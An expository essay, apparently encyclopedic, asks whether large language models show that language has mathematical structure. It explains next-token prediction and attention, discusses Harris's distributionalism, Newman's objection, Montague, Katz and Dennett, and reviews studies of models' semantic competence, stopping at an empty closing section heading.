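# Do Large Language Models Show That Language Has Mathematical Structure?

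## Language models, word vectors and the question in dispute

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every word or word-part that could come next. It can write at length by choosing one, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train the models mostly to predict text, yet the systems answer questions, translate between languages and solve mathematical problems, all of which seem to require some grasp of what words mean.

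Some mathematicians, philosophers and scientists infer from this success that language has a law-like or algebraic structure, which the models have learned. Others think it shows only that words occur in regular patterns, or hold that no amount of text could produce understanding. The debate draws on 1950s linguistics as much as on recent computer science, and it is hard to follow without knowing roughly what a model computes.

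### Predicting the next token

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model continuing the text "So long and thanks for". The model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program draws one of these words at random in proportion to its probability. If it draws "all", the model computes new probabilities for the word after "So long and thanks for all", and assigns "the" a probability of 0.77.

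Strictly speaking, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, while the nine-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy breaks into 27. The difference rarely matters for arguments about meaning, and most of the literature uses the term "words".

The network arrives at its probabilities in two steps. It first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

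p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Here s_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between scores.

During training, the network processes a large body of text, the corpus, and predicts each next token by assigning probabilities to the possible tokens. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly changes the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens.

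Predicting the next word is harder than it may sound. The likely next word after "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" depends on what roses, dahlias and peonies have in common. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires either arithmetic or a stored trace of the same sentence. Models also answer questions by predicting words. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" it gives "Darwin" a high probability. Jurafsky and Martin say that models acquire knowledge of language, concepts and the world through such predictions, though whether "knowledge" is the right word is part of the dispute.

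### From fixed vectors to vectors in context

A neural network does arithmetic, so it needs numbers in place of tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that might be 768 or 1,024 entries long. The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them along with the network's other parameters. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up near one another. Jurafsky and Martin print a map of such points in which "sweet" lies close to "honey", "juice" and "candy" and further from "fried" and "soup".

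Older systems such as word2vec, which researchers at Google released in 2013, gave each word only one fixed vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it referred to rivers or to finance. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, recomputes each token's vector using the tokens before it. In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this with someone who walks along a pond and notices a tree "along the bank".

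The operation that does most of this work is attention. From the current vector of each token, the network computes three new vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with three matrices whose entries come from training. To update "bank", the network compares the query of "bank" with the key of every token so far, "bank" included. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results, which gives a large number when the vectors point in similar directions. The network divides each dot product by the square root of the vectors' length, and softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

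a_i = Σ_{j≤i} α_ij v_j

where v_j is the value vector of token j, and α_ij is the weight of token j in the update of token i. If "pond" gets a large weight, the new vector for "bank" takes over a good deal from "pond" and moves toward the riverside sense. The network resizes this output, adds it to the old vector, puts the sum through some further computation and begins another round. The original transformer of 2017 ran eight attention operations side by side on vectors of 512 numbers. Models stack anywhere from 12 to 96 or more such rounds, and the last vector in the stack yields the scores for the next token.

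Because the model processes text from left to right, a word's vector sometimes has to represent several possible readings. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", "it" could refer to the chicken (if the next words are "was too tired") or the road (if they are "was too wide"), so a useful vector for "it" draws on both "chicken" and "road".

The word "embedding" can mean either the fixed vector that represents a token when it enters the network or the context-dependent vectors that the network builds from it. A geometric pattern in one kind of vector may be missing from the other.

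### Training on text, and training after it

Developers call the stage described so far pre-training. It produces a base model, which continues text and is not much use for anything else. When a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it returned another instruction, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old," instead of an answer. This is a plausible prediction, since lists of exercises are common on the web.

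Post-training turns the base model into something people can use, and Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. In instruction tuning, developers continue training the model to predict the next token, now on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, people (or other models) compare two candidate responses, and developers adjust the model to favour the preferred one. The last stage uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Many current systems also train on images, and many can call a search engine, a calculator or other programs.

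All this complicates any inference from what today's systems can do. Word counts from a corpus don't contain a rater's preference or a verdict of "correct". If a deployed system solves a hard algebra problem, its success may be due as much to the reward signal or a calculator as to the statistics of text. Instruction tuning complicates the inference less, because its examples are so few compared with the trillions of tokens in pre-training that they can hardly be the source of most of what the model has learned. It is much less clear how much of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning. The cleanest evidence about what text alone provides comes from base models and the older word vectors, though these systems are less impressive.

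### The distributional hypothesis

The idea that a word's surroundings reveal its meaning is much older than language models and word vectors. The American linguist Zellig Harris set out to describe languages entirely by which elements occur with which others. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) defined an element's distribution as the sum of all its environments, an environment being the other elements around it in an utterance, each in its position. He observed that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution."

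Harris's example was "oculist". As one collects more sentences, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" turn up in almost the same environments, except in occasional sentences that contain both words, such as a remark that one is a fancier name for the other. "Lawyer" shares some of these environments but lacks many, such as sentences about having one's eyes examined. Harris based the comparison on how often such sentences occur, or on whether a speaker would offer "lawyer" when asked to fill the gap, whether or not the sentences are true. He thought the difference in meaning between two words corresponds roughly in size to the difference between their environments.

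Textbooks also associate the idea with the British linguist J. R. Firth, who wrote in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps!" He was discussing the word "ass", which keeps company with "you silly" and "don't be such an", and he counted this habitual company as only one of the word's meanings. It was one level of a larger analysis that also covered the situation of speech, including who is present, what they do besides talking, which objects matter, and what effect the words have. A text file records little of that situation. In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) conclude from a close reading that Firth and Harris held distinct and often divergent theories, and that Harris confined himself to relations within language while Firth refused to. It is a little odd, then, that Firth's sentence became a standard citation for learning meaning from text alone.

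The distributional hypothesis has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, distribution is evidence of meaning. Words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts, so one can infer meanings from contexts without first settling what meanings are. Lenci (2008), in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*, compares meaning on this reading to a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that produces the observable patterns. In the strong form, distribution constitutes meaning, so there is nothing more to learn about meaning once the distributional patterns are known.

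Lenci uses "strong" slightly differently, for the psychological claim that repeated encounters with a word in context help to form a speaker's mental representation of it. One can accept that claim and still think that the meaning of "dog" has to do with actual dogs. Sahlgren, writing in the same journal issue, comes closer to the constitutive claim. He argues that distributional representations are full accounts of linguistic meaning, given the assumptions of the distributional approach, but an opponent would reject those assumptions.

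Harris's 1954 article supports only the weak form. In it, he denies that a word's co-occurrences can fully define its meaning, or that form and meaning have the same structure. Brunila and LaViolette find in his later work the bolder view that the form of language makes up its meanings rather than merely correlating with them.

The success of word vectors does not show which of the two forms is correct. Vectors built from distribution will place "oculist" beside "eye-doctor" whether distribution is a good symptom of meaning or all there is to meaning.

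### Four positions

The most ambitious position is that the models reveal laws or an algebra of language. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer, infers from ChatGPT's success that language has undiscovered laws. Gastaldi (2021), in *Why Can Computers Understand Natural Language?*, starts from the mathematics of word vectors, an implicit factorisation of a table of words and contexts, and traces its principles back to the structuralist linguistics of Ferdinand de Saussure. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, argue more cautiously that the models can capture the modal structure of language, meaning patterns that hold across possible cases as well as observed ones, even if they reveal nothing of its causes. They point out that Earth-centred astronomy predicted the positions of the planets accurately even though it put the wrong body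 at the centre.

On a deflationary reading, the same success shows only that the models capture the regularities of a corpus. Some test results encourage this reading. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, mention a finding that a simple program that counts short runs of words does surprisingly well on a well-known test of grammar, although they think language models learn much more than this.

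Noam Chomsky and many linguists influenced by him agree with Wolfram that language has mathematical structure, but deny that the models are evidence of it. They locate the structure in a system of rules in the speaker's mind. On this view, a neural network is like clay. It can take almost any shape, so we learn nothing about language when it takes the shape of language. Futrell and Mahowald report this comparison but reject it. The disagreement depends partly on a distinction that Harris had already drawn. He held that distributional structure exists in the language as much as any scientific structure exists in the data it describes, and that whether it also exists in the speakers is a separate question of fact.

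Finally, some people say that what the models capture is not understanding. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defend this view with a thought experiment about an octopus that learns to imitate messages between two people without encountering the things the messages are about.

This last claim is independent of the deflationary one, although the two are easy to confuse and critics of language models often assert both. The deflationary claim concerns what a model has extracted from text, while this one concerns whether extracting it amounts to understanding. Someone who accepts the strong distributional hypothesis can agree that a model contains only patterns of co-occurrence and still deny that meaning is missing, because on that hypothesis the patterns are the meaning. Understanding may require more than meaning, but that would need a separate argument.

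Conversely, a network could contain the exact algebra of English, if there is one, without understanding a sentence of it, because a good model need not share the properties of the thing it represents. Kepler's equations, for example, accurately describe planets orbiting the sun but do not themselves orbit it. Ladyman and Nefdt ask whether language models are good models of language, which is a different question from whether the models themselves mean anything by what they produce.

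## Distributional regularity and mathematical structure: what each would mean

Nobody can settle whether language has mathematical structure without first deciding what would count as having it. Distributional regularity is the easier notion. It is a stable pattern in which words occur near which others, and anyone can measure it by counting in a text. "Mathematical structure" can mean almost anything, from a table of data to an object as independent of human beings as the number seven. Five grades are worth separating, roughly in order of how much they claim:

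- Description: the data form a set that someone can describe in mathematical terms, for instance as a table or a graph.
- Compression: the data contain a regularity, so one can write them down in less space than a plain list would take.
- Projection: the regularity also holds in cases that nobody has examined yet, and so supports prediction.
- Generation: a system of rules or operations produces the expressions of the language and excludes other combinations.
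- Independent existence: the language is an abstract object, like a number, and would exist even if nobody spoke it.

A distributional regularity that continues into new text counts as structure by the standards of compression and projection. Someone who says that language models have found "mere regularities" and someone who says that they have found structure may therefore be describing the same fact. Serious disagreement starts with the standard of generation. Every data set meets the standard of description, for a reason that also undermines some claims that sound grander.

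### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we know the structure of the physical world but nothing of its intrinsic qualities. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. Under the definition he used, two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that the first system's relation holds between two members exactly when the second system's relation holds between their partners. His example is a map with a dot for each person in a group and a line between the dots of any two people who know each other. The dots, with "joined by a line" as their relation, have the same structure as the people, with "acquainted with" as theirs, although dots are nothing like people.

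A teaspoon, the planet Mars and the word "because" have the same structure as Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday under the relation "earlier than". Saying so requires no discovery about the three objects, because in the logic that Russell used, any set of pairs counts as a relation. We can therefore define a relation R that holds from the teaspoon to Mars, from Mars to "because", from the teaspoon to "because", and between no other pair. If we match the teaspoon with Monday, Mars with Tuesday and "because" with Wednesday, R holds from one object to another exactly when the first object's day is earlier than the second's.

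The same three objects also form a cycle, like rock, scissors and paper under "beats", if we define a second relation that holds from the teaspoon to Mars, from Mars to "because", and from "because" back to the teaspoon. If we ignore pairs of a thing with itself, three objects give six ordered pairs and therefore 2⁶ = 64 relations. Together, these relations produce all 16 structures that three objects can have under a relation of this kind. So if we say only that *some* relation gives the objects a certain structure, we have said nothing about them except how many there are.

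Newman called relations like R, which are only lists of pairs, "fictitious", and showed that excluding them doesn't help Russell. If we name the three objects *a*, *α* and *β*, and want a structure with a line from *a* to each of the others but no line between those two, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" produces it, and this relation is more than a list. (Newman's own example has four objects.) Russell's defender must then insist that only important relations count. Newman thought this hopeless, because we can't judge a relation's importance if we know only which things it connects.

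His remedy was to specify the relation. Claims about structure are informative when they concern the structure that "a given, definite, relation" sets up among the objects. This was difficult for Russell, who would have had to admit direct knowledge of at least one relation among things that nobody perceives. Linguists can do it easily, because anyone can check on a page whether one word occurs within five words of another. Once we fix the relation and the corpus, whether "oculist" and "eye-doctor" share most of their neighbours is a matter of fact that could have turned out otherwise.

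Newman's objection arises again when researchers look inside language models, because a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions contains many relations to choose from. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) reports a strong similarity between models' word representations and recordings of human brain activity. The paper notes that Mollo and Millière had raised Newman's objection in this context, and responds that its comparison uses one specified relation, being nearest neighbours, for both the models and the brain recordings. This is a good answer to Newman, but it would be weaker if researchers tried many measures of nearness and published only the best result.

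The philosopher Raphaël Millière also discusses a closely related problem, which is that any network can be said to carry out any algorithm if the mapping between them is contrived enough. *Keeping it real* (Millière 2026), a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, offers two safeguards. Researchers can use only reasonably simple mappings, and they can require the proposed algorithm to predict what the network does with unfamiliar inputs and under new interventions. A non-trivial claim about structure thus needs a relation and a way of matching that are fixed independently of the result, as well as a test it could fail, in effect a test of projection.

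Not everyone thinks Newman showed that structural knowledge is trivial. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings. On the first, we know only that some relations or other satisfy our theory, which tells us little more than how many objects there are. On the second, we know a great deal, because we know a particular structure and lack only the identity of the objects in it. Many critics of language models describe something like this second case, a detailed network of relations among words with no information about what the words stand for.

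### A die, some parentheses and English

A fair die is a good test of the grades because it has little of the structure people look for in language. A record of 1,000 rolls is easy to describe, but no code can compress it below an average of log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits per roll. If the die is loaded to show six half the time and every other face a tenth of the time, the average falls to about 2.16 bits, because a code can use fewer bits for the most common result. This kind of compression depends on some outcomes being more likely than others.

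Still, the fair die follows a law. Each face comes up about a sixth of the time, in future rolls as well as past ones, and swapping two faces wouldn't change the probabilities. So the frequencies project to new rolls, even though the sequence doesn't compress. A record can also compress without its frequencies projecting. If a fair die shows 16 sixes in 60 rolls, a code that favours sixes will slightly shorten that record, not counting the space needed to describe the code, but will on average lengthen the next one. Meeting one of the five grades therefore doesn't always mean meeting those below it. A fair die also supports no interesting claim about generation, because a rule that generates its sequences would have to allow every sequence.

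Balanced parentheses are at the other extreme. Two rules generate all of them: the empty string is balanced, and if x and y are balanced, so is (x)y. Only 5 of the 64 possible strings of six parentheses are balanced, and only 16,796 of the 1,048,576 strings of twenty. A balanced string of twenty parentheses therefore takes about 14 bits to record instead of 20, and the same rules apply to strings of any length.

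Short-range counts will not fully reveal these rules. A program that sees only the last four symbols, "))))", cannot determine whether a fifth ")" may follow, because this depends on how many parentheses were open before. But if we had a full list of which continuations complete which beginnings, we could sort the beginnings by the number of parentheses they leave open. For example, "(" and "(()" accept exactly the same continuations because both leave one parenthesis open. This sorting would be enough to define the language, so in this case the full distribution and the system of rules are equivalent.

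A sequence can have a generating rule that no amount of counting would reveal. Futrell and Mahowald adapt an example from Wolfram, who contrasts the digits of pi with those of 3227/555, or 5.8144144144…, where "144" repeats forever. The repetition gives us the millionth digit without further calculation, while for pi they see no good way to find it except to run the computation. They conclude that "Compressibility is structure." But pi is an awkward example for that claim, because a short program can print its digits even though they look like the rolls of a fair ten-sided die in every count of frequencies so far. If counting and prediction do reveal structure in language, this is because the structure of language, unlike that of pi, shows up in how often things occur.

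English certainly leaves such traces. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that printed English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, compared with 4.75 bits if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely. In an experiment on projection described by Futrell and Mahowald, Ahuja and colleagues trained neural language models on English-like text in which the subject always stood next to its verb. The text contained sentences like "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table." Two rules fit such a text equally well: the verb agrees with its subject, or the verb agrees with the noun just before it. The rules give different results only on new sentences, where the second produces "The key to the cabinets are on the table." The models preferred "is", as English speakers do.

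The training text didn't favour either rule, so the preference came from the learner's bias towards some generalisations over others. Even when a regularity is genuine, then, one can't tell from the corpus alone how a learner will extend it to new cases.

Generation is harder to establish for English than for programming languages, whose rules people wrote down beforehand. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) points out that neural models also succeed on programming languages, which "are clearly the product of a generative grammar." If a model's success with English showed that English has no grammar, its success with code would show that code has none, which is absurd. The paper concludes that high performance is irrelevant to theories of grammar. This follows for performance scores alone, but less clearly for evidence about how a model achieves them, such as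 the experiment on agreement.

### Harris: distribution as the structure itself

Zellig Harris thought that distributional regularity, properly stated, was mathematical structure, rather than evidence for it or a weaker form of it. Harris (1954) wrote that a language has "a structure of relative occurrence" beyond the facts about what occurs with what. Finding this structure takes a mathematical search for a simple set of statements that cover those facts, and he allowed that several such sets might exist. He developed the idea at book length in *Mathematical structures of language* (1968), which appeared in a series of tracts on pure and applied mathematics.

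Harris starts from the fact that combinations in language, unlike the outcomes of a fair die, are not equally likely. The linguist Bruce Nevin reports Harris's observation that whatever we use to describe a language is itself built from the words and constraints of language. The linguist therefore has no outside position from which to define the language's elements, and can rely only on the fact that some combinations are likelier than others. A description of a language is a description of these departures from equal probability, and the smallest adequate description is the most revealing.

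Harris (1982), in *Mathematical Analysis of Language*, shows how much a single relation, dependence, can describe. A word depends on a class of words if it can occur in a sentence only with a member of that class. "John", "music" and "book" depend on nothing. "Sleep" requires one word of that kind, as in "John sleeps", and "write" requires two, as in "John writes music". "Continue" and "probable" require one word that itself depends on something, and "because" and "entail" require two. "John's writing music continues" is therefore a sentence, while "John is probable" is not.

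Harris sorts words by what they depend on, and sorts the things they depend on only by whether those depend on anything themselves. His definitions never mention nouns, verbs or meanings. Within a class, he distinguishes individual words by how likely they are to occur with particular other words. For example, "motor" often occurs with "work", seldom with "sing" and hardly ever with "think". The result, he writes, is a set of arbitrary objects "defined only by their participation in a relation". This set is a mathematical object, and language is one realisation of it. Harris contrasts this with the ordinary use of mathematics in science, where a researcher takes objects that another discipline has already identified and describes how they combine.

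On Harris's view, the dependence among occurrences of words, stated in full, is both a distributional regularity and a mathematical structure, so we don't have to choose between them. The view also survives Newman's objection, because Harris specifies exactly which relation he means, even if the objects it relates are arbitrary.

The weak point is the phrase "stated in full". According to Harris, the sentences people say don't form a well-defined set, since many are marginal, such as "The baby gave a crawl." He gets a well-defined set by adding sentences that nobody says. For example, he treats "His early childhood was unhappy" as a shortened form of "His early situation of being a child was unhappy", and argues that the shortening loses no information. Even so, the distribution that satisfies his algebra is idealised, and deriving it from corpus counts requires a theory of which sentences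 to add and which exceptions to explain away. The "or" in the title question need not be exclusive, but the step from distributional regularity to mathematical structure still needs an argument.

### Montague and Katz

Around 1970, the logician Richard Montague made a different case that language is mathematical. He held that natural languages do not differ in any theoretically important way from the artificial languages of logicians. To support this, he wrote exact rules for fragments of English, pairing each rule for building a phrase with a rule that computes the phrase's meaning from the meanings of its parts. For example, "Every student sleeps" is true if every member of the set of students is also in the set of things that sleep.

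Harris agreed that language is a mathematical object, but he distinguished it from logic. In the 1968 book, he assigned sentences degrees of acceptability greater than 0 and up to 1, and held that this ordering gives sentences and words their sense, whereas logic and mathematics use only truth values. He also rejected the logician's practice of defining one language from within another, because he thought there was no position outside natural language from which to define it.

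The two views call for different evidence. Harris's structure connects words with other words, which are all found in text. Montague's structure also connects words with things outside the text, such as students, sleepers and ways the world might be. A program that predicts text well has captured something that bears directly on Harris's claim and may also bear, less directly, on Montague's. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to their commentators, think it possible in principle that language models have come to implement Montague's kind of semantics in vectors, and they present this as a hypothesis for research.

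The philosopher Jerrold Katz, who had worked within Chomsky's programme, took the strongest position. In *Language and Other Abstract Objects* (1981), he argued that sentences are abstract objects, outside space and time, and that linguistics is therefore closer to mathematics than to psychology. This view is called Platonism about language, and a comparison with arithmetic explains its appeal. If psychologists discovered something new about how people add, the facts that number theorists study would not change. Katz thought that English is likewise distinct from speakers' knowledge of it, so the facts about which sentences are English would stay the same even if speakers' brains turned out to handle English by clumsy shortcuts.

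An old objection to Platonism in mathematics applies here too. Abstract objects don't cause anything, so it is hard to see how anyone finds out about them. Katz answered that we know them by reason and intuition, as he thought we know numbers. A further difficulty is particular to languages. Countless abstract objects differ from each other by only a rule or two, and something must make just one of them English. The obvious candidate is the behaviour of English speakers, which brings back the psychology and history that Katz wanted to keep out.

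Evidence from language models cannot settle this question. A Platonist and someone who doubts that numbers exist can use the two rules for balanced parentheses equally well, and they will make the same predictions about which strings are balanced. Likewise, a model would predict English text equally well whether or not English existed apart from its speakers.

### Real patterns, and where they lie

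A more modest realism about grammar lies between Harris's algebra and the statistics of a corpus. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if describing a system in terms of it supports prediction while leaving out a great deal of detail, even if a more basic description exists. Futrell and Mahowald retell his example of aliens who predict human behaviour from atomic physics alone. The aliens can work out that a certain clump of atoms will move towards the coffee shop. But because they lack the idea that a person wants coffee and believes the shop sells it, they need an enormous amount of calculation to make a prediction that we make at once. Dennett concludes that beliefs are real patterns.

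Futrell and Mahowald say the same of grammar. Even if no part of a neural network's machinery for subject–verb agreement corresponds neatly to "grammatical subject", the concept still makes it far simpler to predict whether the network will choose "is" or "are". On their account, this makes the concept real, and the reality of grammatical structure also helps explain why language models work. A network that learns to predict text has to find compressed representations of the preceding text, and grammatical structure, if it is real, is part of what makes that compression possible.

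In terms of the five grades, a real pattern combines compression and projection. As Millière objects, this is a fairly low bar. Many stable statistical regularities would meet it, presumably including the bias of a loaded die. Linguists have traditionally wanted a grammar to also give the steps by which structured expressions are built and transformed. Millière thinks experiments on the insides of models can test for such steps. Futrell and Mahowald hope so too, but expect messier answers.

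In *The language of real patterns*, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman (2026) raise a different problem. They accept real patterns and connect them with the modal structure that scientific models can represent, but they ask whether these particular patterns are in linguistic output, meaning what people say and write, or in cognition. Linguists who follow Chomsky look for them in the mind, while computational linguists have mostly worked with output. A further question is whether the patterns that a language model tracks are also those in speakers' heads.

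Nefdt and Ladyman develop the point with another of Dennett's examples, the Game of Life. This is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which a simple rule about the number of live neighbours determines each cell's state at the next step. Larger shapes emerge from this rule, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid, and one can predict their movements without calculating every cell. Here the simple rules are at the bottom and the complicated patterns emerge on top. Futrell and Mahowald describe the reverse, with messy circuits at the bottom and tidy grammar on top. If language resembles the Game of Life, formal grammar might be its basic physics, and patterns of usage would emerge from it. Nefdt and Ladyman add that formal linguistics, unlike physics, does not always yield predictions.

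Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs make a better comparison than gliders. Even people who have never considered whether the moon is made of cheese believe that it is not, and probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to such a belief. We can still predict people's behaviour by attributing beliefs to them. Futrell and Mahowald think the objects of linguistic theory plausibly work like beliefs, in both brains and neural networks.

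This shows how a grammatical pattern could be real without a single mechanism behind it, but not that human grammar works that way. A network with tangled circuits can behave as if it followed rules, but simple rules in a speaker's mind could produce much the same sentences. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence about what Chomsky calls I-language, the system of rules inside a speaker's mind. Nefdt and Ladyman also allow that there may be no need to choose, because formal rules and statistical models could each represent part of the structure of language, much as climate scientists use several incompatible models for different purposes. Language models give more direct evidence about patterns in what people write, because they predict text.

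## Semantic competence and the argument from success

Any argument from the success of language models to the structure of language starts with the premise that the models reliably do well on tasks whose answers depend on what words and sentences mean. We can call this reliable success semantic competence without supposing that the models understand language, just as we can call a calculator good at sums without supposing that it grasps what numbers are. The evidence for the premise is much stronger than it was in 2023, partly because the models have improved and partly because researchers have found faults in the tests.

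### Who deceived whom

Early studies had conflicting results. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reports 12 experiments from the psychology of language, on topics ranging from speech sounds to conversation. ChatGPT reproduced the human pattern in 10 of them, and Vicuna, another chatbot, in 7.

*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2024) reports a much worse result for seven models on questions that look easier. In one item, John deceived Mary and Lucy "was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Answering it only requires matching a passive with its active paraphrase and keeping three names apart. As a group, the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 did best with 83%, and Llama 2 and Falcon got 66%. Each model answered every question three times,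 and Google's Bard changed its answer on about a third of the items. The 400 people who took the same test averaged about 90%, and 51 of them made no mistakes.

Leivada (2025), a member of the team, concluded that intelligence and reasoning "cannot emerge as a side product of statistical inference." Seven models are weak evidence for such a general claim, especially since one of them scored 83%.

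Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, gave the same items to 120 new participants. Half read each question on the same page as its statements, and got 85% right. The others saw the question only after the statements had disappeared, and got 73% right. Rakshit and colleagues prefer the second figure as a benchmark, because readers normally go back over a text only when they have failed to understand it. But a language model has access to the whole text at every step, so the first group seems the fairer comparison. In December 2025 the team tested two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini and GPT-5, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and both scored higher than the participants who could reread.

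The retest also revealed problems with the original scoring. In 40% of the items, the question was about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually do to each other. Someone who reads that Mary kissed Alice may well infer that Alice kissed Mary, but the answer key counted this as a mistake. People and the weakest models made more errors on these items. Rakshit and colleagues then asked 350 people to review 840 of the models' longer answers. At least four in five reviewers agreed that 191 answers marked wrong were right, and that 54 marked right were wrong.

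The team's most surprising result concerns Llama 2, which scored only 66% on its generated answers. When the team instead compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" after each question, the correct word had the higher probability on every item. A low score may therefore reflect the method of extracting answers as much as the model.

High scores also need some caution, because the items were online before OpenAI released GPT-5 and its training text may have included them. But this test isn't the only evidence for semantic competence. As Futrell and Mahowald observe, anyone can now have a long and coherent conversation with a leading model. It is hard to see how a system could do that if it regularly mixed up who had done what to whom.

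### The aliens called glarts

Invented words make a stricter test because they can't have appeared in a model's training text. *Examining Chat GPT with nonwords and machine psycholinguistic techniques* adopts this method, which psychologists have long used with people. The best-known recent dispute over an invented word is about "glart".

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, told OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini-high to pretend that "glart" refers to a group of alien creatures and also to the action of pleasing. They then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. The first five words form a sentence, which means that aliens whom aliens please in turn please aliens. The sixth word is left over. The model nevertheless called the string grammatical, and it accepted a version with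 eight words as well. (Seven words would have been fine, provided the last was "glart": aliens whom aliens please, please aliens whom aliens please.)

Futrell and Mahowald replied that even they, as professional linguists, weren't sure of the answer. The instructions don't specify whether "glart" takes an object, or whether its subject is the one who pleases or the one who is pleased. When they tried the prompt on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues wanted, with the caveat that the answer would change if the verb worked like the Spanish "me gusta", where the thing liked is the subject. However, the string they print has five words rather than six, so the two models may have received different sentences. The exchange shows why Futrell and Mahowald don't generally endorse testing models with single prompts.

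o3-mini-high had mixed results on the 25 prompts other than "glart". It gave reasonable answers about whom "they" refers to in sentences about mean professors and nice teachers. In a list of 16 sentences, it correctly rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones, but it also rejected three of the five that Murphy and colleagues considered grammatical. One of these was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which works if Saul is, for example, a pet that Jimmy might win. The model picked the more common reading of an ambiguous sentence about six chairs around a table, but its explanation did not allow for the reading with more than one table. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that they had no human scores for comparison.

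The missing human scores matter because ordinary speakers often disagree with linguists about such sentences. Rakshit and colleagues asked participants to rate seven sentences that critics had used against earlier models. One was "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine but has no clear meaning. The participants' average rating contradicted the linguists' verdict on six of the seven. Murphy and colleagues counted it as a failure when o3-mini-high accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", but most people would probably make the same mistake. In Rakshit and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the participants' at 0.60. When the researchers told it to answer as an expert in generative syntax, it agreed with the linguists on five of the seven sentences.

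The psychologist Gary Lupyan thinks such questions miss the point. He writes that his five-year-old uses language very well but can't draw a parse tree or explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) concludes that use is what counts. This is a good defence of the models, but it implies that verdicts about grammar aren't evidence for or against competence, even when they are right, like Claude's.

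### A rule that small models missed

A failure is easier to interpret when researchers know exactly what there was to learn. To create such a case, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues, in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* (2026), wrote out the numbers from zero to two million in English words. For each of several chosen probability distributions, they drew a sample, trained a small network of about 6.3 million parameters on it, and compared the network's probabilities with the true ones.

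The networks soon formed number names correctly more than 99% of the time. They also learned most of the distributions. In one, the probability of a number rose and fell in a cycle of ten, so numbers with the same last digit were equally likely. The gap between the true and the learned distribution, on a standard measure, shrank by 98% during training. But when the cycle length was three, the gap grew by 6%. By the end, the network treated all numbers as roughly equally likely, although those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by three were about 14 times as common as those that leave a remainder of 2.

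The wording of number names reflects a cycle of ten. "Twelve" and "thirty two" take the same place in it, and a network can learn this from the final word. Ranga and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they describe divisibility by three as a deep semantic property that syntactic patterns don't reveal. Because 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000 all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by three, one can test for divisibility by ignoring the words "hundred", "thousand" and "million" and adding up the rest. For "one hundred and five" the sum is 1 + 5 = 6, so 105 is a multiple of three. This rule is shorter than the grammar of number names, which the networks learned easily, and it could be found in the frequencies of the training text.

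These networks were tiny, and today's large models have no trouble with divisibility by three, but there is still reason to be careful about what we infer from a model's success. A network may predict most of a language's patterns and still miss a very simple rule if its method of learning makes that rule hard to find. A model captures the regularities that suit its way of learning, which needn't be the simplest or most fundamental ones.

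### What later training adds

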